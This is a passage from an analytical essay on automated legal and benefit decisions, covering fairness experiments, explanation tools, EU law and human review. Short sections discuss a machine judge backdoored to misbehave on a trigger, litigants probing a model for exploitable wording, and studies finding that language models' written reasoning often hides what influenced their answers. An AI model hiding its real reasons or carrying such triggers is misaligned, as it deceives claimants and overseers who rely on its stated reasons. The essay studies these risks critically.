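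Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. He leaves most of the details to later work. He also argues that software might spare welfare claimants some of the shame of asking an official for help. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports Huq's view that people should demand better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that human failings don't by themselves justify using machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

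One of Huq's examples shows a weakness in his proposal. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused housing assistance. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. A tool could meet Huq's standard, be right about 99 applicants in 100, and still refuse her. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modeled on due process, which would serve her better. The two rights work well together, since calibration reduces mistakes and a right to contest helps the people harmed by those that remain.

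### One program in every court

As with Robodebt, a mistake built into a program affects everyone whose case has similar facts. Suppose a state replaces 200 referees, who each get 5 percent of cases wrong for different reasons, with one program that gets 4 percent wrong. Fewer people receive a wrong ruling, but the program's errors may all fall on the same kinds of claimant. Those claimants will also lose on appeal if the appeal body uses the same program.

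Volokh suggests having several independently designed programs vote. If three programs each err in 10 percent of cases, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong in 2.8 percent of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three make the same errors, the majority is wrong in 10 percent. Language models learn from much of the same text, so the true figure would probably lie between the two.

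A single program is also a tempting target for hackers, who could make it behave normally until a case contained some trigger. Volokh points out that they would gain far more this way than by bribing one judge. If the public could run the program, litigants could try thousands of versions of a filing to find wording that exploits a flaw.

The people who lawfully control a machine judge may be a greater danger than hackers. Human judges are independent partly because there are many of them and they are hard to remove. A government that dislikes their rulings usually has to change the law in public or wait for vacancies, and a judge under pressure can refuse or resign. If one program decided every case, a minister or a software company could change its instructions overnight, and no judge would be there to object. Accuracy tests don't remove this danger, because they apply only to the version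 tested. Courts could take control of updates and publish every change, but the few people who approved the updates would then be extremely powerful.

When a company controls the program, fair procedures can make its rule less arbitrary, but they can't justify the company having that power. Abiri gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts. Huq also worries about concentrated power but doubts that individual rights can fix it, since scattered people rarely manage to use their rights together. He thinks breaking up that power would be more direct.

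### When consent is enough

An arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement. Two construction firms may settle a payment dispute by tossing a coin, so they may also let a program settle it. By agreeing freely, they give up any claim to mercy or to a human judge. Volokh therefore sees arbitration as a good place to test machine judges. He suggests that business and consumer groups could agree on test cases and acceptable results before endorsing a program. However, consent doesn't resolve the worry about control, because thousands of separate contracts could all name the same model.

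The warehouse worker is not free in this way. If the agency offers her a machine ruling today or a human one in eight months, choosing the machine may show only that she couldn't wait that long. Her consent would mean more if the human ruling came almost as quickly and choosing it carried no penalty.

Republican political philosophy offers a different basis for authority over people like her. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. The state also interferes with people who never agreed to it, for example by taxing them, but Pettit argues that this need not dominate them if they can effectively contest what it does. To do that, they need decisions made for reasons they can challenge, a channel for complaints, and a forum that will hear them impartially.

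On this view, a machine judge could have legitimate authority over the worker without her consent, but only if she received reasons she could dispute and could appeal to someone who doesn't rely on the same program. If a minister could secretly change how the program decides cases, the worker would be in the same position as the slave with the kind master, even if every ruling so far had been correct.

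## What people subject to AI decisions regard as fair

Pettit's standard can help decide whether a machine judge deserves authority, but it can't predict whether people would accept one. Researchers have tested acceptance with experiments. In most of these experiments, participants read a short story about a legal decision and rate how fair the decision was. The researchers randomly vary details, such as whether a judge or an algorithm decided.

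### A day in robot court

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, gave 1,710 Americans one of three stories about a man named John. In the first, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens. In the others, he asks for bail after the police find marijuana in his car, or for a lighter sentence after a bank teller dies of a heart attack while he robs her. John always loses. The stories differed in three other ways:

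- Either a human or an algorithm decided. The stories described both as highly competent.
- John either got a hearing or did not. A hearing before the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words.
- The decision either was or was not interpretable, meaning that anyone could use a flowchart to work out how much each factor had counted.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, using an algorithm lowered the rating by 0.47 points, while a hearing raised it by 0.30 and an interpretable decision by 0.31. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people and got similar results. The algorithm lowered the rating by 0.58 points, while a hearing raised it by 0.29 and an interpretable decision by 0.30. These effects are modest. Even the largest, 0.58 points, is about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much participants'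 ratings varied), judging from the study's standard errors.

A hearing before a machine raised perceived fairness about as much as a hearing before a human. Participants thought an algorithm that offered both a hearing and an interpretable decision was about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. That comparison matters most where the human process has few safeguards, as in the Utah trial, where judges set bail online without hearing from the defendant. When a human judge offered the same safeguards as the algorithm, participants thought the human was fairer.

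Chen and colleagues also tried to estimate how much different beliefs contributed to the gap. Participants' beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of it, their beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent, their beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective for 12 percent, and their beliefs about whether John felt he could voice his arguments for only 2 percent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers couldn't test. If they are roughly right, the gap should shrink as people come to believe that software is accurate. Telling people so may not be enough, since the stories had already described the algorithm as very accurate.

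The gap did not differ significantly among the three stories, but the ratings themselves varied widely. When a human decided, the average rating was 3.6 for the camera story, 4.6 for the bail story and 5.0 for the sentencing story. Participants may have felt sorrier for a customer with a faulty camera than for a bank robber. If so, their ratings of the procedure partly reflected whether they thought John should have won.

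### Trust and willingness to go to court

In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to imagine their own divorce, rather than judge the treatment of a stranger like John. Both spouses had agreed to separate, and either an experienced local judge or a fully automated system would handle the case.

In the larger of two experiments, with 1,214 people, trust averaged 6.6 out of 9 for the judge and 5.7 for the algorithm, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. Willingness to submit the case to the court differed much more, at 8.3 out of 11 for the judge and 5.4 for the algorithm, or 1.04 standard deviations, even though participants expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper.

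Trust in the algorithm fell further when the story included emotional complications, such as a spouse's mental health problems. Technical complications, such as a mortgage and an inheritance, made no significant difference. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* found that people accepted AI in court more readily if it could understand the parties' feelings, and also if it always gave the same answer to the same input. People therefore seem to want both consistency and attention to the person, which can conflict when a claimant asks for an exception.

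### Reasons for a refusal

Explanations had a larger effect in Germany. Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people three official refusal letters in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. An Afghan asylum seeker could not move to a reception center near his sister, a mother did not get a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student did not get into a master's program. Each letter either had a human signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

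The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, for example, the mother received one of five versions:

| Version | What the letter told her | Change in the rating of automated decisions, all three cases |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | Only that she had no place | – |
| Empty reason | The agency had followed the "applicable regulations" | +0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity at the centers parents choose | +0.48 |
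| What would have changed the result | She could have had an offer if she had considered centers farther away | +1.10 |
| Specific cause | The centers she chose had no places | +1.22 |

These changes are measured on a seven-point scale that combines the fairness of the outcome with that of the applicant's treatment. When no reason was given, participants rated human decisions 0.58 points higher than automated ones. With either kind of individual reason, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. Participants rated an automated refusal that included a specific cause about 0.6 points fairer than a human refusal with no reason.

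In the daycare case, participants also thought it fairer to explain the decision, by telling the mother that her chosen centers were full, than to offer recourse, by telling her she should have looked farther away. The second message may sound as if it blames her for wanting a center within walking distance. In the other two cases, participants found the two kinds of reason about equally fair.

The empty reason is more troubling, because it raised ratings without telling the applicant anything useful. In the university case, when a human had decided, participants rated a letter with the empty reason as fairer than one that stated the actual admission rule. Perhaps they disliked the rule once they knew it. An agency that cared only about its ratings would have had a reason to keep its letters vague.

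### A human with the final word

In 2026 Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia published a follow-up with two other researchers, which HKU Law's *Benjamin Chen et al on Mitigating the Judicial Human–AI Fairness Gap* (2026) summarizes. Its two experiments, with 7,651 participants, compared a human judge, an algorithm, and a human who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. According to NJB's announcement of a talk on the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the human's review was sometimes thorough and sometimes brief.

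Adding a human eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human barely looked at the recommendation. The researchers warn that this allows "human-washing," where nominal human oversight makes a flawed automated process seem legitimate.

Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people viewed joint decisions much like human ones. But the researchers had only 264 participants, and if they divided them equally among the three kinds of judge, they could easily have missed a small difference.

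A larger American experiment produced a conflicting result. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, asked 1,800 people about a judge deciding bail or a sentence. On a five-point scale of procedural justice, a judge who relied on expertise scored 3.44, one who combined it with an AI tool scored 3.35, and one who relied entirely on the tool scored 3.21. The drop in score was therefore about 60 percent smaller when the judge combined the two than when the judge relied entirely on the tool.

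The experiments differ in ways that may explain the conflict. Every story in Fine and colleagues' experiment had a human judge, so it measured how people feel about judges who defer to software. Three of the scale's four questions were about judges in general, which probably made the differences look smaller. Participants were also told that the third judge relied fully on the tool, whereas a brief review may reassure people if nobody describes it as deference.

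People may also care more about who the decision-maker is than about technical details. In an experiment on algorithmic policy enforcement with 223 people, Yurrita et al. (2025) varied the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of the data. Only the profile affected how able participants thought the decision-maker was.

### Appeals, winning and losing

Fewer studies have tested the right to challenge a decision. In a 2023 experiment with 267 people, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues described an automated loan decision and varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process, and whether the applicant could contest the result. Being able to contest the result made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. Human oversight had no detectable effect. That conflicts with the courtroom experiments, possibly because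 people expect a human judge more than they expect a human loan officer.

Winning can affect how fair people think a decision is more than any of the factors above. In 2020, Ruotong Wang and colleagues told workers on an online job platform that an algorithm had decided whether they earned a valuable qualification. Workers thought the algorithm was fairer if they had passed, and this mattered more than whether they were told that it was heavily biased against some groups. Most of the legal experiments can't measure the effect of winning, because John and the German applicants always lose.

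In a laboratory game played for small sums of real money, players who had held back money from a shared project chose whether a computer or another person would punish them. They generally rated the two as equally fair. But when there were two possible penalties, and the computer picked one at random while the person could choose, players thought the lighter penalty was fairer if it came from the person. They apparently gave the person credit for choosing to be merciful, which the computer hadn't done.

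### How the safeguards rank

The American and German experiments both used seven-point scales, so a rough ranking is possible:

| Safeguard | Gain in perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| Reasons specific to the case | 1.1 to 1.2 points |
| A human with the final say | Roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points |
| A statement of the general rule | About 0.5 points |
| An interpretable method | About 0.3 points |
| A hearing | About 0.3 points |
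| An empty reference to regulations | About 0.3 points |

The figure for a human with the final say is an estimate, based on the assumption that human review closes between 60 and 100 percent of a gap of about half a point. Part of the lead for specific reasons may come from the German scale, which included questions about the outcome as well as the procedure. The hearing may deserve a higher place, since about a fifth of the participants in Chen and colleagues' experiments misremembered whether John had one. A right of appeal and a favorable result have no comparable figures, though winning probably belongs near the top.

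### Differences over time and between groups

The gap has not disappeared as AI has spread. The follow-up to the robot court experiments still found one in 2026, and so did Demir and colleagues. It is harder to tell whether the gap has narrowed, because the experiments used different stories and questions. Testing the 2020 stories again on a similar sample would be a cheap way to find out.

Americans and Germans reacted similarly, but *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than human experts' decisions in important judicial matters. Usefulness isn't the same as fairness, but Yalcin and colleagues cite other research in which people did consider automated decision-makers fairer. They suggest that algorithmic judges may be more popular where courts have a poor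 reputation, but they couldn't test this because all their own participants lived in the United States.

The type of decision matters too. Henning and Langenbach found that giving specific reasons nearly closed the gap for university admissions, leaving 0.06 points, but left 0.26 points for daycare. Perhaps people are used to impersonal selection at universities but expect a person to think about where a small child spends the day.

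People who distrust human judges do not necessarily support machines. In the 2026 follow-up, giving a human the final say closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. Fine and colleagues emphasize that Black participants saw more fairness in decisions made with AI. But Black participants also gave judges higher legitimacy ratings overall, and race did not significantly change the effect of AI on those ratings.

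### What observers can't tell us

People who spend a few minutes reading about John have no stake in whether he goes to jail. People who lose a real case may care much more about the result, or about whether anyone listened to them. Yalcin and colleagues cite research by Ayelet Sela, who questioned people after an online dispute process and found that they viewed software favorably as a mediator but unfavorably as an arbitrator. The Civil Resolution Tribunal surveys people with real disputes, but few of them reply, and humans make the tribunal's binding decisions.

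The algorithms in the older stories also behaved very differently from current language models. A system that could ask John when he first noticed the smudge might make his hearing feel more real. It would also write better prose, which could make a wrong ruling easier to accept. In experiments published in 2025, Eike Schneiders and colleagues found that people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's.

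Observers in an experiment cannot check a reason against the facts. If a letter falsely states that the warehouse worker told her manager she was leaving, a participant would probably find the refusal well explained, but the worker would know at once that the reason was wrong. Experiments with observers may therefore overstate how much specific but false reasons reassure the people affected.

But sometimes the affected person can't check either. Suppose the software in the daycare case reads an old list and misses a free place at one of the mother's chosen centers. The letter tells her that all of them are full, and an official signs it after a glance. Judging by the experiments, people would see this as much fairer than an unsigned refusal with no reason. The mother might agree and not appeal, whereas a refusal that seemed unfair might have led her to phone the center. The process would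 have high perceived legitimacy but little normative legitimacy, because it gave her a false reason and nobody checked it.

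## Notices, reasons and explanations

The mother in the daycare example could not tell that her letter gave a false reason, because it didn't show where the agency got its information. To challenge a decision, a person needs to know which rule the agency applied, what it believes the facts are, and where each fact came from. They also need to know where to object and by when.

### One refusal, four notices

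Suppose a single mother in Britain claims help with her rent under a simplified scheme with an income limit of £300 a week. She earns £250 a week at a bakery. Until May she also earned £90 a week as a cleaner, and the agency's software still counts that job. It puts her income at £340 and refuses the claim. The agency could tell her about the refusal in four ways:

| Type of notice | What the agency writes |
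|---|---|
| Bare result | We have refused your claim for help with rent. |
| List of factors | We have refused your claim. The factors that mattered most were your income, your savings and the size of your household. |
| Counterfactual | We have refused your claim. With £40 less income a week you would have qualified. |
| Full reasons | We have refused your claim. Regulation 12 sets an income limit of £300 a week. Wages count towards it and child maintenance does not. We found that you have £340 a week: £250 from Hill Bakery (payroll record, September) and £90 from Park Cleaning (payroll record, May). You can ask us to look again, and send new evidence, by 30 November. |

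The bare result gives her nothing to check. The list of factors is hardly better, because income would also matter in a correct refusal. The counterfactual could help her find the mistake. If she finds out that the limit is £300, she can work out that the agency put her income at £340, £90 too high, and she may remember that the cleaning job paid that amount. But she could also take the message as advice and ask the bakery for fewer hours, giving up wages to qualify for a benefit she was already entitled to. With the full reasons, she can see the mistake at once and send proof that the cleaning job ended.

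Other mistakes would be easier or harder to spot:

| The agency's mistake | Bare result | List of factors | Counterfactual | Full reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It counts a job that has ended | No | No | Perhaps, if she knows the limit | Yes |
| It counts child maintenance as income | No | No | Perhaps, but not why the total is wrong | Yes |
| It overlooks a letter she sent | No | No | No | Yes, if it lists all its evidence |
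| It picks her file for checking because of her nationality | No | Only if it admits this | Only if someone tests that change | No |

A notice can accurately explain a decision without revealing why the case was selected for checking. The Dutch tax authority used nationality to help choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and a parent's refusal letter could have been entirely accurate without mentioning this.

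### What common explanation tools show

An income limit is simple arithmetic, but many agencies use models that estimate a probability from dozens of facts, and computer scientists have built tools to explain the results. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three of them:

- A counterfactual search looks for a small change in a person's facts that would have flipped the result.
- LIME changes the facts slightly many times, records how the model's estimate moves, and fits a straight-line approximation that gives each fact a weight and a direction.
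- Anchors looks for a few facts that nearly always settle the result for similar people, whatever else changes.

A model may have been right about a person even if the explanation defies common sense, as it did for the loan applicant who would have done better by asking for more money. Freiesleben and colleagues proved this for all three tools, even when the common-sense rule is correct. Common sense can also be wrong. A lender has a good legal reason to accept an 18-year-old and reject an otherwise identical 17-year-old, even though people expect nearly identical applicants to get the same answer.

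One of their grounds for reversing a decision is disagreement between equally good models, which implies a minimum chance of error. Suppose the agency could just as well have trained any of 100 models, of which 70 would reject a claim and 30 would approve it. If the facts warrant rejection, 30 models are wrong, and if they warrant approval, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong. In general, if a share s of the models would approve the claim, the chance of error is at least the smaller of s and 1 − s, provided that the agency has the facts right.

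Freiesleben and colleagues want agencies to report this disagreement, show people the data held about them, and let them try corrected facts in the model. Showing people their data takes little work and would catch the error about the cleaning job. Training many rival models takes much more, and it makes sense only where the agency is predicting something, not where it is just comparing £340 with £300.

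### Enough for a review or enough to reverse

Evidence that is too weak to reverse a decision can still be a good reason to review the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes two standards. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, and the overturn standard if it justifies changing the result. The claimant's bakery payslip and the £40 message together meet the triggering standard because the sums don't match. Proof that the cleaning job ended would meet the overturn standard.

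Counterfactuals can be strong evidence of discrimination. A job applicant who learns that he would have got an interview if he were white needs little else to demand a review. But the test must change the right characteristics. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were changed at once. Testing k characteristics in every combination requires 2^k − 1 tests, which is 3 for two characteristics and 31 for five. An organization that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can also pick a harmless one, which other researchers call explanation hacking.

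It is harder to show that a generally accurate model is wrong about an unusual person. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can see from the counterfactual that the prediction depended on his diet, but he needs medical knowledge to see why the pattern doesn't fit him. For data errors, Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals inefficient and would instead ask people whether their records are correct.

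One proposal would let people put several questions of their own to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the subject. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. The proposal seems realistic for disability claims, where a mistake can leave someone without support for years, but the case workers would be expensive in a program with millions of small decisions.

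### Explanation, justification and the record

The computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argued in 2021 that explaining an automated decision is not enough to make it legitimate, because people must also be able to see it justified and to contest it. An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons for accepting it. For example, "Our software found two jobs in your payroll record" is an explanation, and "The regulation counts wages from every job you hold" is a justification if the claimant still holds both jobs. If she has left one of them, she can accept the explanation as true and still win her challenge, because the justification no longer applies to her.

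Henin and Le Métayer designed a tool, Algocate, that produces evidence for and against a disputed decision based on stated norms. Freiesleben and colleagues object that someone would first have to write out every norm in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments. An income limit could probably be written that way, but "good cause" for leaving a job would lose much of its meaning.

A justification also has to be kept long enough for someone to examine it. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) asks what a decision record must contain so that a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. The full reasons given to the rent claimant cover several of them, including what evidence the agency used, which rule it applied and how she can object, but not others,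 such as who decided and what the decision does not establish. The last omission can matter a great deal, because a finding that her income was too high is not a finding that she lied. Michigan's unemployment software treated the two as almost the same.

The record must also be true, and software cannot check that from the record alone. Brandes wrote a false record that reported a dissenting vote as agreement, and it passed every automated check. Another invented record accurately described a wrong decision. The decision relied on a rule that applied only to changes made after a clinical trial had begun enrolling patients, but the recorded dates showed that the change came earlier, so a reader could find the mistake by checking the dates against the rule. This is the best argument for full reasons, since an honest record of a wrong decision gives the claimant what she needs to challenge it.

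Requiring reasons does not guarantee useful ones. Brandes examined 25 real statements from an EU database in which online platforms report why they restricted content or accounts. In 18, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, though the exact count is uncertain because a language model did the grading and Brandes checked it. One platform had filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". A benefits agency could fill its own mandatory fields the same way.

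### Reasons written by language models

When software compares an income with a limit, its developers can make it print the figures it used. A language model, however, can produce a well-organized explanation with a rule, findings and sources even if something else led to its answer. Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer.

To test whether a model's reasoning is faithful, researchers often ask it the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of the cases where it had changed the answer. Earlier tests found rates of 25 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7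 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, both of which have since been replaced.

These rates depend partly on the grader. Three grading methods applied to the same answers produced rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. That gap is bad for claimants, who would normally receive only the final answer.

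Whether a model's reasoning discloses an influence also depends on how that influence reaches the model. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to them. Every model stated this less often when the clue came through a software tool than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from something like an email chain. A program that drafts benefit rulings works mostly from documents of this kind. The experiment used questions of opinion, though, so the rates may differ for legal claims.

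Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested legal reasoning directly. They gave models the facts of a human rights case and asked whether the state had violated a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Then they kept the facts and asked about a different article. They ran similar tests with US court decisions and confidentiality agreements. Told to name the governing authority, the seven models named the correct one in 67 to 100 percent of answers. Switching it changed the verdict far less reliably:

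| Material | What the researchers switched | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases and US Supreme Court opinions | The article or legal topic | 30–77% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The contractual obligation | 43–50% |
| Excerpts from US court decisions | The name of the cited precedent | 0–22% |

A model may be right to leave its verdict unchanged, since two articles can lead to the same answer on the same facts, and an excerpt may contain enough law to decide the case without the precedent's name. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at 12 confidentiality cases in which the correct answer changed with the obligation. A model that applied each obligation correctly would have changed its verdict every time, but the models changed theirs in only 50 to 67 percent of cases. Some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes, and the samples are small.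 Even so, a correct citation in a draft is poor evidence that the cited law decided the case. *Know Your Limits* (2026) similarly found that, with contracts and other legal text, models often give classifications that look logically grounded without carrying out the logic.

A model's answer can be correct even if its written reasoning misrepresents how it reached that answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how much models depended on earlier steps that their written reasoning did not present as support. On mathematics and multi-step questions, this hidden dependence was associated with greater uncertainty, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was correct. A claimant who proved that a model's stated reasons were not its real ones would therefore still have to show that she should have won.

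Most of these tests used open-weight models, which are some months behind the best commercial ones. Commercial models often give researchers less to test because some of the reasoning is hidden. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predict the outcome of freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Depending on the instructions, the model averaged about 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (words or parts of words) of hidden reasoning per case, and about 960 to 1,340 in its visible assessment. OpenAI charges for the hidden reasoning but does not release it. It can provide a summary, but with one set of instructions the summary was empty half the time.

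Adding a legal expert's step-by-step method to the instructions made the reasoning seem more thorough to law students but did not improve the predictions. The students rated thoroughness at 4.45 out of 5 with the method and 3.95 without it. Accuracy was 77 percent with the method and 82 percent without it, a difference of one case out of 22. Always predicting a violation would also have scored 77 percent.

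### Whether human judges are different

Human judges also write reasons that may not be their real ones, which is Posner's paradox of the official story. Raina and colleagues compare a model's hidden reasoning to a court's undisclosed deliberations and assess only the published reasons. On this view, a claimant has lost fairly if the letter states the law correctly and its facts are true, even if the judge's or model's hidden reasoning is never disclosed.

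That reply works well for the rent claim, where the rule and the facts lead to one answer, but less well when the law leaves room for judgment. A referee could write respectable reasons for either side on whether a worker had good cause to quit, so an improper influence, such as the worker's dialect, could decide the case without appearing in the ruling. Judges have this problem too, but writing reasons sometimes makes them realize their first view was wrong. A model's written reasoning can also change its answer, though the tests above give little assurance that it will.

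One advantage of models is that their stated reasons can also be checked by Volokh's method of rerunning a case with one detail changed. If removing an employer's letter reverses a draft ruling that never mentioned the letter, the stated reasons were incomplete. Agencies that use models to draft rulings should regularly run this test on a sample of cases.

### What European law requires

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to a fully automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be such a decision. But the ruling did not settle how much a company has to explain, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

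The CJEU took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce its decision, so she sued again. An expert appointed by the second court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose her data, the formula, and the value it had assigned to each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the information.

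According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. Giving her only the result or a list of factors would clearly not meet the requirement either. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual would help, but it might not reveal all the data the firm used.

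The words "actually applied" also pose a problem for agencies that let language models decide alone. If a model's written reasons might not be what produced its answer, sending them to the claimant may not satisfy the duty.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more decisions but requires less detail. It applies when an organization uses the output of certain high-risk systems as the basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, even if a person makes the final choice. Someone who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. A letter could arguably meet that standard by stating that software calculated an income of £340, without mentioning the payroll record from May. The Act's rules for benefit systems do not apply until December 2027.

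Some older laws come closer to the full reasons in the example. Brandes notes that when an Australian statute requires written reasons, they must set out the findings on material facts and refer to the evidence for those findings. In the United States, courts judge a federal agency's decision by the grounds the agency gave at the time. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones, which prevents it from replacing a reason that a claimant has disproved.

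### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

In 2011 Idaho's Medicaid program, which pays for care for people on low incomes, cut the budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities. A formula had set the new amounts, and the state's letters did not explain the cuts. When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union asked how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret. A federal court made the state disclose the formula.

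The lawyers then learned that, before building the formula, the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and gaps. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the cuts in *K.W. v. Armstrong* because the notices were inadequate. The trial judge ruled in 2016 that the formula itself violated due process. As one would hope, the demand for an explanation led to the evidence that the method was bad, but this took lawyers and several years of litigation.

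Arkansas made a similar change in 2016, when software replaced nurses' judgment in deciding how many hours of home care disabled people received. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and found that the software mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes. The data also contained mistakes. One assessor had recorded that a person had no foot problems because they were an amputee.

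A claimant who was told only her new number of hours could not have found any of this. In 2016 a federal judge found Arkansas's letters inadequate, and a state judge later struck down the system because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it. Public notice lets disabled people and doctors question a formula before anyone loses care, while even a good personal letter arrives after the state has chosen the formula.

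### Trade secrets, gaming and double standards

Companies object that explanations expose their trade secrets, an argument that helped keep the workings of COMPAS from Eric Loomis. The EU's approach is better. A company that claims the information is secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides. EU law also bars member states from ruling out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria did.

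A judge who inspects the company's secret without the claimant may still miss errors that only she would recognize. The judge would not know, for example, that the claimant stopped cleaning offices in May. So the claimant needs to see at least the facts recorded about her, which are not the company's secrets. In the rent example, the regulation is public and the wages are her own. Secrecy becomes a serious obstacle only when a purchased model effectively replaces the rule, and an agency can avoid this by requiring disclosure in the contract or buying a different product.

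The second objection is that people who understand a system will game it. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are better placed to do this, which could worsen inequality. The danger is small for an income limit, because the limit is already public in law and employers report the wages. It is real for fraud detection. If an agency announced that several claims from one address trigger a check, organized fraudsters would use several addresses. An agency can reasonably keep such triggers from claimants while giving full reasons for every refusal. But someone independent must then inspect the triggers, or an agency could use nationality as one without anyone noticing.

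Critics also argue that a right to explanation holds software to a higher standard than human officials. This is mostly wrong about a right to full reasons. *Goldberg v. Kelly* required New York's welfare offices to give detailed reasons in 1970, when caseworkers made the decisions. The objection is stronger against a right to question a model repeatedly or to see reports of disagreement between models, since nobody offers a claimant the opinions of 100 other caseworkers. Both are easier to defend when one model decides thousands of claims, because a flaw that one claimant finds may affect many others.

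## Human review before a decision takes effect

A notice reaches a claimant only after the agency has decided. Human review is supposed to catch mistakes earlier, while the refusal is still a draft. The laws that require this review rarely set a standard for how well the reviewer must perform. This is a serious gap because a reviewer can also change correct outputs.

### When a check reduces errors

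Three numbers determine whether review helps:

- m is the share of the software's outputs that are wrong.
- d is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects.
- f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

The errors that remain are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer added:

final error = m(1−d) + (1−m)f

Suppose reviewers catch 40 percent of errors and wrongly change 5 percent of correct outputs:

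| Software's error rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 4% | 16% |
| 10% | 6% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 6.1% |

A tool that barely met the requirements of Nevada's contract would be in the middle row, where review makes the rulings slightly worse. With the most accurate tool, review triples the error rate.

Review reduces errors only if md > (1−m)f, meaning that more than half of the changes reviewers make have to be right. This is equivalent to m > f/(d+f), so these reviewers break even at an error rate of 0.05/0.45, or about 11 percent. In 1,000 cases at a 10 percent error rate, they fix 40 outputs and spoil 45. At 2 percent, they fix 8 and spoil 49.

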